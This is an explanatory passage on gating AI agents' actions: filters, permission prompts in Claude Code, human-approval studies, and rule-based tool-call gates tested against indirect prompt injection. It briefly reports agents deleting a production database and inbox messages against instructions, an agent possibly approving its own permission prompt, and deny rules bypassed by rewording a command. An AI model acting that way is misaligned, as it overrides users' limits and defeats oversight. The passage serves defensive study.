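Anthropic reduced the computation needed for filtering by checking exchanges in two stages. The first classifier adds very little computation because it reuses values that the main model has already computed. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a more intensive check, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not itself cause a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used less than one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a larger classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had added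 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

### Why text cannot settle permission

Even a filter that never misjudged a text could not enforce the shop's daily refund limit. Like a rule without memory, it has no record of earlier refunds, so it would treat an order to refund 190 dollars the same way whether the customer had already received 380 dollars that day or nothing.

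Microsoft says the classifiers its customers use often get isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what data the agent has already handled. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) finds that existing guardrails for content safety do not carry over to compliance with an organisation's policies. In 2026, researchers tested a content-safety model on agents' actions, and it let through most of the unauthorised ones.

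The shop could add the day's total to the text that the filter receives. The filter would then have to compute whether 380 plus 190 exceeds 500, which a line of ordinary code that checks the tool call does correctly every time.

### Why the system prompt is not an enforcement point

Many developers put such limits in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. The refund agent's prompt might include "Never refund more than 200 dollars". A model that usually obeys will then make fewer forbidden requests. But the model that receives the instruction also writes the tool call, so no separate component holds the request for checking.

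The model also processes the instruction in the system prompt as part of the same sequence of tokens as text from strangers, such as the customer's email and the courier's note. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write, but this priority is a learned tendency that can fail. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in a prompt as one more instruction in a hierarchy whose upper layers the model's developer controls.

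Models can also break these rules when nobody is attacking them. Pitis and colleagues cite a test in which the share of instructions a model followed fell from above 90% with one instruction to below 60% with six. They also describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in April 2026, although its system prompt forbade destructive operations.

A filter that applies a written policy has part of the same weakness. It reads the policy and the text it judges as one sequence, so hostile text may mislead it. However, the filter only decides, and ordinary software acts as a separate enforcement point that holds the reply until the filter's verdict arrives.

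### From policy document to prompt

Most organisations already have their rules in documents written for people. Turning these into instructions for a filter is known as policy-as-prompt, and two papers from 2025 have that name in their titles. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, automate the conversion for AI agents:

1. A language model goes through design documents and picks out sentences that state a rule. It sorts them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs, and a second model checks the result.
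2. The system attaches examples from the documents to each rule. The result is a "policy tree" that links every rule to its source.
3. A program turns the tree into two prompts, one for checking inputs and one for checking outputs, with examples of compliant and forbidden text.
4. Security engineers approve the prompts, reject them or ask for changes.
5. In operation, a model applies the prompts and returns a verdict with a short reason, and the software allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert.

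Kholkar and Ahuja tried this on two internal company systems, one for human resources and one for security staff, and compared the extracted rules with rules that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for the human resources system and 19.4% for the security system. With the finished prompts, GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% of the test texts correctly. They consider this useful as a first line of defence that blocks whatever falls outside the permitted scope. But an error rate above 25% is high for an automatic gate, and the accuracy figures do not separate wrongly blocked requests from wrongly allowed ones. Newer models would probably do better, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that exceptions would remain difficult.

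Some of the loss happens because the documents rely on people to interpret them. For example, the shop's handbook might let staff "use discretion where a customer has been seriously inconvenienced". An experienced employee knows roughly what that covers and whom to ask. A prompt must either define what it covers, which replaces the discretion with a new rule, or repeat the sentence and leave the model to interpret it. Neumann and colleagues warn that communities may end up rewording their rules to suit what a model can apply.

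Rewording the prompt also changes verdicts, even when its meaning stays the same. In the other *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform under differently worded versions of one policy. A version with headings and bullet points did best and a wordy one did worst. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were both about 79% accurate but gave different verdicts on some requests, which a comparison of overall accuracy would miss.

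When such a filter makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the policy, the wording of the prompt or the model's interpretation caused it. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt with the reason for it, and testing several phrasings before choosing one. So at the shop, every change to the filter's prompt, even to its punctuation, has to go through the same merge and evaluation gates as changes to the agent's own prompt.

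## Asking a person to approve each action, since 2025

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, so a mistake can destroy a week's work before the agent produces a reply that a filter could check. Developers of these agents therefore put an enforcement point before each action and made the user the decision point. According to Sawers, in *Claude Code gets ‘auto mode’ to cut approval fatigue*, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users to approve every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) from its debut in early 2025.

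The user knows what they wanted the agent to do, information that no filter has. Two studies from August 2026 measured how well people use that knowledge when an approval prompt appears.

### From a command to a prompt

Suppose one of the shop's developers asks Claude Code to change how the refund agent counts the daily total. The coding agent asks to run `npm test`, which runs the shop's tests. Claude Code holds the command and shows it to the developer with a short description. She can approve it once, approve it and save a rule so that Claude Code doesn't ask again, or refuse.

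Rules can settle a request before it reaches her. An allow rule lets a matching command run, an ask rule always produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command. Her settings might contain these three:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Bash is the program that runs the commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. `git commit` records a change, and `git push` sends recorded changes to the shared repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific the rules are.

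| Command | First match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | allow | Runs |
| `git commit -m "New total"` | ask | Prompt |
| `npm test && git push` | deny, because of the second half | Blocked |
| `git push --dry-run`, after she adds an allow rule for it | deny | Blocked |
| `git -C . push` | none | Prompt |

The last command also pushes her changes, but the deny rule misses it because the rule compares text and this command is written differently. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The developer still gets a prompt because Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most commands that no rule covers. In the terms used for other gates, Manual mode's default verdict is to escalate.

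If a developer chooses "don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run tests, Claude Code writes an allow rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The breadth of an allow rule determines what the agent can run without asking. A rule for `npm test` covers one job, while a handwritten rule for `python` followed by any text covers every Python program the agent can write, including one that deletes files or pushes code.

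The agent could also try to edit the file that holds the rules. Claude Code runs a separate check on writes to its own settings, which saved allow rules cannot satisfy. This addresses Anderson's condition on tampering. An administrator can also set rules that individual developers cannot override.

### Modes that skip the prompts

A developer who wants the agent to work through her lunch break can't stay at the keyboard to answer prompts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six settings that trade interruptions against oversight:

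| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that only read | The user decides |
| acceptEdits | Also edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
| plan | Research for a written plan | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
| auto | Reading, edits in the working folder, and whatever a classifier lets through | The classifier blocks it; after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the user decides |
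| dontAsk | The same as in Manual mode | Claude Code denies it |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few commands, such as deleting the home folder, still need approval |

Rules apply in addition to the mode. Deny rules block matching commands even in bypassPermissions mode. Allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code don't apply in auto mode.

A person, like a webhook, can fail to respond, and Claude Code then fails closed. In auto mode and bypassPermissions, if a command would delete the home folder, the terminal shows an approval prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers. After three such prompts go unanswered, it denies further commands of this kind immediately.

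Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Unless a developer changes the settings, a model now approves or blocks most shell commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research and open-source permission systems. It finds that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails.

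### What people approve in practice

Anthropic made the change because of approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of prompts around the launch of auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

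Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Stronger evidence of inattention is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the whole task, and the user makes one decision. Still, a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers users catch.

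Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users have either used it or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same in practice. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

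### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a mock environment, with none of their own projects at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also checked the same commands with auto mode's classifier.

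The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
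| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if a command ran only when both the classifier and the tester approved it, the two checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is barely better than the classifier alone, and it requires a prompt for every command. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have helped most.

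Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can also explain only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

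Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The mock environment probably made the testers less careful than a developer whose customers' data is at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. These factors seem unlikely to account for a gap of 75 points. More seriously, Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions.

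Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to such analysis. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and because shares of flagged sessions do not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

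### Rules that people write in advance

People might do better if they set limits calmly before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 scripted actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and planning afterwards. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

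Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

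| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), after adjustment for the action and its place in the day. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

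The rules protected so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 participants in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total, and 148 of these went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

In three of the categories, "ask" was a reasonable choice because "never" would also have blocked useful actions, such as booking the airport ride. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not have known this when they chose. People also relented when faced with a specific request. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to a similar example beforehand but written an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these they approved the action.

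It is less clear why people with rules approved so much more than people without them. Part of the gap may arise because those who disliked an action most chose "never" and saw no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreach went ahead under the rules, including cases without a prompt, compared with 40% when participants decided every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't test this. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't reliably indicate how well they were protected.

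### Why the two studies disagree

In Yan's experiment, approval of each action stopped slightly more overreach than automated review, whereas Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers. Yan's result is only weak evidence against Anthropic's, because a gap of under 6 points between groups of 34 and 44 people could easily arise by chance. Yan also tested each group only against the one with self-written rules.

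Automated review also worked differently in the two studies. Anthropic's classifier could block a command, while the model in Yan's experiment could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. It passed all 7 overreach actions to the participant, so people made every decision about overreach in both groups. If the model had instead blocked every action it passed to the participant, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions.

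That leaves the question of why Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when they decided every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. Several differences could contribute:

- **Population.** Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language, such as "Read your private messages". Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in the text of a command. They were professional testers, but that doesn't mean they read every command closely.
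- **Number of prompts.** Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 prompts. Length alone can't explain the gap, since testers missed most of the commands even early on.
- **Task.** Yan told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant. The testers' job was to code, and each prompt interrupted it.

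Yan and Anthropic also counted different things as failures. Nobody doing ordinary coding work wants a clearly dangerous command to run, but a traveller may be glad of an unrequested call to the airport. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call and only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Some of what Yan counts as unblocked overreach was therefore probably welcome. Yan's figures are better evidence on whether people hold an agent to the task they gave it, and Anthropic's on whether they notice a rare danger during routine work. Anthropic's conditions are closer to normal use of a coding agent that produces dozens of prompts a day.

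### Where a person's approval still helps

Human approval makes most sense when requests are rare, the stakes are high and the person knows or can find out something the software cannot. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Developers seem to want something similar. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. That preference doesn't show that such check-ins are safe, since Yan's participants were comfortable with a design that protected them poorly.

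Suppose the refund agent requests 2,000 refunds a month, 40 of them above 200 dollars. A clerk who had to approve every refund would answer about 95 prompts per working day, nearly all for amounts that a fixed rule can check more reliably. If the gate applies the limits and sends him only the 40 large requests, he sees about two a day. He has time to look at the photograph of the kettle and phone the customer, which adds information the gate did not have. The shop can check whether he reads the requests by occasionally inserting a fake one that he should refuse, which never reaches the payment service even if he approves it.

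For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the action proceeds. The shop could do this for refunds within the limits by holding them for an hour. Because this method treats silence as consent, it is unsuitable for anything the shop cannot undo.

Software can also use a person's earlier answers to decide when to ask. Hedwig, a coding agent from Shukla and colleagues, asks less often about a part of the code after the developer has repeatedly approved changes there. This treats each approval as evidence that the developer judged the action safe. If people approve 97% of requests without reading many of them, the agent may end up asking less often because of approvals that involved no judgement.

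The enforcement point must also issue the request for approval, rather than leaving the agent to decide when to ask. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. Even a prompt from the enforcement point fails if the agent can answer it, as an agent could by sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to press "Yes". Anthropic's classifier treats this as an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions. The shop's clerk should therefore approve refunds through an account that the refund agent cannot use, unlike the one Manji shared with his agents.

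## Fixed rules on an agent's tool calls, since 2025

Most of the refund agent's requests don't need to go to the clerk, because ordinary code can check them, and its checks are as thorough at the end of the day as at the start. Since 2025, researchers and cloud companies have built gates that apply fixed rules to each tool call before the tool runs.

### From tool call to verdict

The software around the model pauses the tool call and puts the tool's name, its arguments and any other facts the rules need into a fixed structure. The decision point applies the rules to that structure, and the software enforces the decision.

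A mistake in building the structure can make the rules useless. Suppose the model writes a refund call that states the amount twice, first as 190 and then as 1,900. Programs differ in which amount they keep, so the gate might check 190 while the payment service pays 1,900. The software should therefore pass on the structure it checked and discard the model's original text.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for deciding whether to allow each tool call, including calls that only read data, instead of granting one broad permission when the agent starts.

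### Where to put the gate

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing the tools on a server and calling them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Because the format is the same everywhere, an organisation can put a proxy between its agents and these servers to check every call and forward only those that the rules allow. The agent's own software or the tool's server can also apply the rules.

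| Place | What the gate has access to | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The conversation, earlier calls and the documents the agent has read | Agents built without the gate, and programs that the agent writes and runs |
| An MCP proxy | All calls and results that pass through it, from any agent, but the conversation only if the agent's software sends it | Tools connected in some other way, and direct calls with a stored password |
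| The tool's server | The tool's current records and requests from every source, but usually nothing about what the agent has read | Other services with the same effect, and anyone who can write to the records directly |

If the shop runs its own refund service, the limit of 500 dollars a day belongs there, because that service has the complete list of refunds and also handles calls that bypass the agent's software. But the refund service can't detect that the agent has just read an email with planted instructions, so a rule about that has to be in the agent's software. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an example of this placement, a runtime that separates what the model proposes from what the host program authorises. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

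### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification with working code. Developers could already use general policy engines such as OPA, but these have no model of an agent's run, so developers must decide when to call the engine, which facts to send it and how to apply its decision. Microsoft says each agent framework has its own hooks for this, so organisations rewrite the same policy for every framework they use. With ACS, a team writes one manifest that specifies which policy applies at which point, and the host (the software that runs the agent) loads it.

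ACS has eight interception points:

| Point | What the shop could check there |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Whether the agent has the approved settings |
| `input` | The customer's email, before the model reads it |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything that the host is about to send to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the host acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | The name and arguments of a refund call |
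| `post_tool_call` | The order record, before it goes back to the model |
| `output` | The final reply to the customer |
| `agent_shutdown` | Whether the log of the session is complete |

At each point, the host gives ACS a snapshot of the agent's situation, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, a password for the chat service Slack is harmless while the agent posts a meeting summary, but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

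ACS runs any classifiers named in the manifest, adds their results to the snapshot and sends the combined policy input to the policy engine. The verdict is allow, warn, deny or escalate, and the host carries it out. ACS fails closed if the policy, evidence collection or verdict processing fails.

For the refund agent, a simplified policy input at `pre_tool_call` looks like this:

```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
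  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "customer": 4471, "amount": 190 }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "refunds_today": [ { "customer": 4471, "amount": 190 } ]
  },
  "tool": { "name": "refund" }
}
```

The snapshot lists what this customer has already received today. The shop can write its limits in Rego:

```
package refund_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

amount := input.policy_target.value.amount
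paid := sum([r.amount | some r in input.snapshot.refunds_today])

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.tool.name == "refund"
  amount > 0
  amount <= 200
  paid + amount <= 500
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
  input.tool.name == "refund"
  amount > 200
  paid + amount <= 500
}
```

The third line denies any call that neither of the two rules below it covers. The variable `paid` adds up the earlier refunds. The condition `amount > 0` excludes negative refunds, which would lower the total and make room for more. Suppose the customer received 190 dollars in the morning, and the agent then makes three calls:

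| Call | Earlier refunds in the snapshot | New total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 260 | 190 | 450 | escalate, and the clerk refuses |
| Refund 190 | 190 | 380 | allow |
| Refund 190 | 190 and 190 | 570 | deny |

### The same call with a worse snapshot

ACS keeps no memory between calls. Everything the policy needs to know about the past has to be in the snapshot, and the host has to put it there. If the host gets this wrong, the third call can have a different outcome:

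| What the host puts in `refunds_today` | `paid` | Verdict on the third call |
|---|---|---|
| Both earlier refunds | 380 | deny |
| Only refunds from the present conversation, which began after the first one | 190 | allow |
| A copy of the ledger from before the second refund | 190 | allow |
| Nothing, because a programmer forgot the field | 0 | allow |

Failing closed does not help with the last three, because the evaluation finishes without an error. In Rego, the sum over a missing list is zero, so a host that supplies no history gets the same verdicts as one whose customer has received no refunds. The shop can fix this case by adding the line `input.snapshot.refunds_today` to both rules. Then, if the field is missing, neither rule applies and the default denies the call. A check like this cannot detect a list that is present but incomplete.

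Microsoft runs tests to confirm that the .NET and Rust versions of ACS return identical verdicts for identical snapshots. Two hosts that build their snapshots differently can still reach different verdicts with the same manifest. The sample manifest in the announcement is for version 0.3.1-beta. The announcement gives no figures for delay or wrong verdicts, so organisations that adopt ACS now will have to measure both themselves.

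### Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon puts its gate in a gateway between agents and their tools, so a bug in the agent's code cannot switch it off. The rules of AgentCore Policy are in Cedar, a language for access rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (whoever is making the request) on a resource, under stated conditions. For the shop's limit per call, it might read:

```
permit(
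  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when {
  context.input has amount &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so a call without an amount fails. It also denies a request that one rule permits and another forbids, whatever the order of the rules. A team can therefore add a `forbid` rule without risk of widening access.

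Amazon's main example is an agent for medical appointments. A patient may read a record only if the patient number in the tool call matches the number in the patient's login. The model writes the number in the tool call, but the login system supplies the number it is checked against, so no planted instruction can change the login number.

The shop's daily limit is harder to express in Cedar. Cedar rules cannot read files or use the network, which makes them fast and safe to run but means that another system has to supply the running total. Amazon's example rules use the user's identity, the tool's input and the time of day, and none depends on earlier calls. The shop would do better to keep this limit in the refund service.

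Administrators can write rules in Cedar, fill in a form, or describe a rule in English for the service to translate. The service then checks the result for rules that permit too much or too little. Before enforcing the rules, administrators can attach them in a mode that only logs verdicts.

The log-only period is useful because a rule can differ slightly from its description. One rule in Amazon's post is meant to allow requests for appointment slots only from 9 am to 9 pm. The `forbid` version blocks a call if the hour is below 9 or above 21. At 9:30 pm the hour is still 21, so the call passes. The post tests the rule at 2 pm and 3 am, which doesn't reveal the error.

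### Permissions for one task

The shop applies the same rules to every conversation, which works because its refund agent has one job. A general assistant may need to send money in one task but should not touch the bank account in the next, so researchers have tried to derive permissions from the task.

Two systems from 2025, AgentSpec and Progent, began this line of work. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a way to specify which actions an agent may take, which are forbidden and which depend on conditions. Progent goes further and fits the permissions to the task. It lists the permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates the list as results arrive, as *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains. A language model writes the list, and ordinary code applies it.

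A permitted tool can still do harm if an attacker chooses its arguments. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay a bill that contains a planted instruction to send the money elsewhere, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The payment is authorised and only the recipient is wrong, so three systems from 2026 also check where arguments come from.

AgentCap does this with signed permits called capability tokens. Before each call, the agent states what it wants to do and for what purpose. If the policy allows it, AgentCap issues a token for that action, resource, purpose and session, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. Adapted from a money-transfer rule that Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, give, a rule for refunds might be:

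```
grant refund {
  action: write
  resource: "payments/refunds"
  intent: [faulty_goods]
  requires: [get_order]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [customer]
}
```

The token is valid for one call within 30 seconds, and only an agent that already has permission to look up the order can get it. The last line requires the customer number to appear in a trusted source, so a number that appears only in an email fails. The budget limits the number of calls, not the dollar amount, so an agent that obtained three tokens could still pay out 570 dollars in a day.

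The stated purpose is weaker protection than it seems, because the model supplies it, and a model under an attacker's influence can still state `faulty_goods`. Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the purpose only to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each denial, and by default it cuts the agent off after three anomalies in a row. This limits an attacker's attempts to find gaps in the policy. But a customer who got the refund agent to make three forbidden calls could stop it from serving anyone else.

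Before the agent reads any outside content, TraceGrant turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and leaves slots for details the agent has to find out. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the project's owner, the contract permits one message and leaves the recipient open. The shared workspace may supply the recipient, but nothing in it can add a second message. Each approved action gets a single-use certificate, and TraceGrant then checks what the tool did. Liao and colleagues assume that the field naming the owner is authentic. If an attacker can edit that field, the report may go to the attacker without violating the contract.

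*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of rules: the tools and resources a task needs, prohibitions that apply to every task, and steps that must come first in doubtful cases, such as a user's approval. A language model extracts the facts these rules need, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text, and the fixed rules turn those facts into a verdict. Before deployment, a solver searches all combinations of these facts for one in which the rules would break a stated security requirement. If it finds none, the rules will meet that requirement whenever the extracted facts are correct. The proof doesn't cover extraction errors, such as the model mistaking a planted account number for the user's own.

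All three research groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The table gives results for two of the systems under attack.

| System and model | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
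| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1%, 0% | 83.9%, 71.3% |

TraceGrant also recorded no successful attacks in 949 cases, and its agent completed 77.3% of tasks. The papers' results are hard to compare because their undefended agents differ so much. ActGov stopped attacks that had succeeded 6% of the time, but the agent's task completion rate fell by 12.6 percentage points, which is not obviously a good trade. AgentCap's figures come from single runs.

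ActGov's rules also suit only the kind of task they were developed for. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, the agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks without a gate and 60% with rules developed on that benchmark. With rules developed on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, which made it hardly usable.

These designs treat the user's request as trusted. That suits a personal assistant, but the refund agent works for the shop and gets its requests from strangers. If a customer asks for a 190-dollar refund on a kettle she never bought, a contract derived from her request would permit it. The shop has to rely on its own order records and check the customer's email against them.

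### When blocking a call helps the agent

Gates usually reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but a gate can improve the agent's results if the calls it blocks are mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this with an airline's customer service agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated service conversations. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any correctly formed call, so if the agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy, the tool reports success and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. With GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, 78% of observed failures were silent in this way.

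Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates as short programs. Each reads the proposed call and the airline's database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One checks whether the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments permit a cancellation. The gates use no model, and if one crashes, the call goes through.

With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each. A repeat with 15 new runs per task showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance that a task succeeds in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while those without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate makes this difference because it relies on the database rather than on what the customer says.

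Reddy and colleagues then compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution. The comparison included a fifth gate that they had tested but left out of the final set.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
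| Basic economy rules (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| The number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Of the five gates' 320 blocks, 63 were wrong, or about one in five. The baggage gate was nearly always wrong, although it always returned the same result for the same facts. Only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, so nearly all the benefit came from that gate.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. Some of the gain may also have come from the rejection messages, which described what the agent had done wrong. An agent does not always recover after a gate rejects its call. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that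 test.

The gates showed no benefit on a set of retail tasks, where the tools themselves reject forbidden calls. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be due to chance, and a bug in the gates explains much of it. This supports enforcing a rule in the tool's server if the organisation controls that server. Adding a second copy of the rule in front of the tool creates another place for mistakes.

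### Rules about tools and sequences

A tool from an outside developer may do things that the agent's tool call doesn't describe. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) therefore collects facts about each tool before admitting it, using the tool's description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a mock environment and its source code. Logic rules then combine these facts, for example to reject a tool that can run commands and also uses the network.

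One test of fixed rules covered 16 tools, eight of them harmless and eight modified to misbehave while keeping their original descriptions. Without the source code, the rules classified 14 correctly, rejecting six malicious tools and no harmless ones. With the source code, they rejected a seventh malicious tool but also two harmless ones, so the number classified correctly fell to 13. The source code did not improve accuracy because legitimate administrative tools have many of the same powers as malicious ones.

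Once a tool is in use, ToolGuardian also checks sequences of calls. It can block a network request that follows access to sensitive files, even if each step would be acceptable alone. It was correct in all 20 test scenarios, as were conventional code and a language model with full instructions. Ravindran and Deochake point out that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so ToolGuardian's score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real cases, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

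### How much unneeded privilege gates leave open

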